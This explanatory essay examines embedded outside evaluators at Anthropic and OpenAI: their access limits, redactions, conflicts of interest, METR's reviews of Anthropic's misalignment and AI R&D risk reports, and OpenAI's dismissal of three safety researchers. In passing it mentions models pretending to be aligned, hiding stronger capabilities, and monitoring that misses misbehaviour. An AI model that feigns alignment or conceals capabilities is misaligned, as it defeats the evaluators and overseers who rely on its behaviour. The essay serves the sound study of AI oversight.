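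OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo may study only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just for being unfavorable. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey METR proposed. Even a very good study of that run would not show whether other runs had the same problems.

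In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Slack messages could show what worried employees before anyone wrote a formal report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

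The companies' financial roles also differ. METR still charges no fees, but Anthropic now gives it equipment and offices as well as free use of its models. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI will supply the computing and tools for Apollo's and Transluce's tests, but the terms thezvi quotes include no fees. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but the prospect of such a large sale could influence an evaluator far more than an ordinary fee.

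### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how much a little inside information can change an evaluator's view. The review assessed Anthropic's claim, made in a report about its own models, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

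The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had employee-like access, so this was not an embedded assessment. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

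A simple model shows why the grounds matter as much as the verdict. Let $c$ be the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, $m$ the chance that such a model would try, and $s$ the chance that safeguards would then fail. The risk is

$$R=c\,m\,s$$

If $c$ is 1%, the risk cannot exceed 1%, however high the other two numbers are. Suppose a later model raises $c$ to 50%. The risk is then 0.5% if $m$ and $s$ are both 10%, but 4.5% if they are both 30%. An evaluator who could not tell 10% from 30% could reasonably have called the earlier model low-risk but would struggle to say the same of the later one. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a low-risk verdict based on limited capabilities can stop being valid as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

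Anthropic's argument that it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment in the models also depends on how independent its lines of evidence are. It calls such misalignment "very unlikely" based on four of them: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behavior, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Taken individually, it says, each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each line of evidence had a 30% chance of looking reassuring even if the model were misaligned. The chance that all four would look reassuring is less than 1% if they are independent ($0.3^4\approx 0.008$), but 30% if the same weakness affects them all. Someone with only the report can see that the argument needs some independence, but evaluators would need to examine the training and tests directly to check whether there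 is enough.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn their conclusion about the overall risk, which depended mainly on capabilities. But a careful outsider with only the public report would have been too optimistic about monitoring, which will matter more as capabilities grow. Since the public can't see the examples, readers have to trust METR's judgment of how serious they were.

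### More access, less to check

METR published a review of another section of the same risk report 16 days later, on November 5, covering the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. The wider study took about 11 weeks and included interviews with employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

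In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low as of mid-July. But they thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that its public report understated how much development was accelerating. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

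The data seem to have changed minds at METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the trend looks much clearer with unreleased models included. Its author, thezvi, was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Inside access may therefore have added less than METR's surprise suggests, although it did let outsiders test a figure that had previously come from the company.

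METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted, and it reported that the public version omitted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. The redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the heavy redactions make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

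Both reasons are plausible, and the second concerns safety. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what readers learned about its research. Readers outside the company can't judge whether it redacted more than it needed to.

The two reviews addressed different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of access. They do show how access can make an evaluator better informed while leaving readers with less to check. Readers can compare much of the October review's reasoning with Anthropic's public report, but they have to trust METR more for the November review. A second organization could reduce the need for trust by reading the unredacted evidence and stating publicly whether METR's conclusions followed from it. A few more people would learn the secrets, but they wouldn't be published.

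### Whether closeness weakens scrutiny

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic's staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those people. Under auditing rules, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

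Social ties, like shared assumptions, probably matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in a judgment that catastrophic risk is "low". METR's two reviews are some evidence against simple favoritism, because both criticized Anthropic on important points. But both also accepted Anthropic's main conclusion, and no reviewers without such ties have judged the same evidence.

Dependence could also affect which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues warn that if embedded assessment on the companies' terms becomes normal, it will reinforce a narrow, developer-centered purpose for independent evaluation. An embedded team can learn a great deal about a company's training runs without learning how a hospital or school uses the finished product. This is a reason to fund other evaluators as well, since studying how a hospital uses the product requires different access and probably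 different people.

Staff numbers are another constraint. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people with employee-level access will also face "employee-level volume". They could spend most of their time keeping up with incident reports and training records, and Krell expects important material to go unread. The six-day investigation at OpenAI supports this concern. The team could partly address it by closely reading a random sample of records, so that its picture doesn't depend entirely on what the company or an AI assistant points out.

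Confidentiality prevents METR's embedded team from sharing its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. If all six members are technical staff, they make up about a quarter of the 25 whom METR listed in November. The other 19 may include someone who would recognize a strange result immediately, but the team can't show it to them. Anthropic has a real reason for this restriction, since a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest other protections, such as supervising evaluators, vetting them, limiting what they take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Some of these have drawbacks. For instance, an employee may be less frank if a company supervisor is listening.

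Charnock and colleagues propose to address evaluators' dependence on the developer by setting the terms in advance. They want continuous assessments and a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing a request for information, and could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable. Serious concerns that remained unresolved would go to the board or another oversight body. These terms would make it harder for a company to obstruct an assessment quietly, but unless the law required the arrangement, the company could still end it.

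### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

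The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, even though the job was to talk to METR. Balesni, quoted by thezvi, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate that same week for small improvements in access, despite the public promise of employee-like access.

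The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Companies need rules about sensitive information, and someone can break them while trying to help an evaluator, but a company can also enforce them more strictly against people who cause it trouble. In either case, other employees saw three colleagues closely involved in an outside investigation lose their jobs. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

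Even a modest change in employees' willingness to talk could have a large effect on what evaluators learn. Suppose ten people know about a flaw in a safety test, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

If caution reduces each person's chance to 5%, the figure falls to 40%. If they stay as willing as before but the evaluator may speak to only two of them, it falls to 36%. Limiting the evaluator to a list of approved contacts can therefore lower the figure about as much as caution does, even if nobody on the list hides anything.

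OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lists the employees Apollo's assessors can talk to. OpenAI chooses them, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise a concern with them privately. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

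Requiring confirmation has some technical merit, because employees can be mistaken and a good evaluator would look for other evidence anyway. But some facts, such as a manager's spoken instruction to skip a test, may leave no other evidence. For those, the evaluator depends on OpenAI to confirm something that may embarrass the company. Written rules on what employees may share, with protection for anyone who follows them, would let employees know what they can safely say and let the company enforce its rules without seeming to punish candor.

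### Skills for working inside a company

Anthropic requires its outside evaluators to know how to assess a model's capabilities and how an evaluation can go wrong, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned. Embedded evaluators also need skills that are mostly unnecessary for testing finished models.

Reconstructing an incident is more like investigating a security breach than running a benchmark. The team has to work out which logs should exist, notice which are missing, and put events from several systems in order. Someone who has investigated break-ins will know that an empty log can mean that nothing happened or that the recording failed. When AI agents do much of the reading, the team also has to design checks on their work, such as mixing in records whose contents it already knows.

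Interviewing skill also matters more inside a company. An engineer may not realize that a routine workaround is important, so a good interviewer asks what happened the last time an alert went off instead of whether the monitoring works. Evaluators who share offices with the people they interview also need practice at staying friendly while they keep asking awkward questions.

The team then has to judge whether the company's argument follows from the evidence. Buck Shlegeris thinks that generating facts and analyzing evidence need different skills, which is a problem for a team of six that has to do both under confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues expect that it will sometimes take several organizations to cover all the necessary expertise. OpenAI's agreements already divide the work this way, with Goodfire studying the models' internal workings and Transluce examining the quality of OpenAI's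 tests. The division will work less well if confidentiality prevents the groups from comparing their findings.

Evaluators also need to plan for redactions before they collect evidence. A team that expects its exact figures to be redacted can ask the company to agree in advance to let it publish a range, the method behind it, and a statement of how much the conclusion depends on secret data. METR's estimate of an acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times is useful to readers even though they can't see everything behind it.
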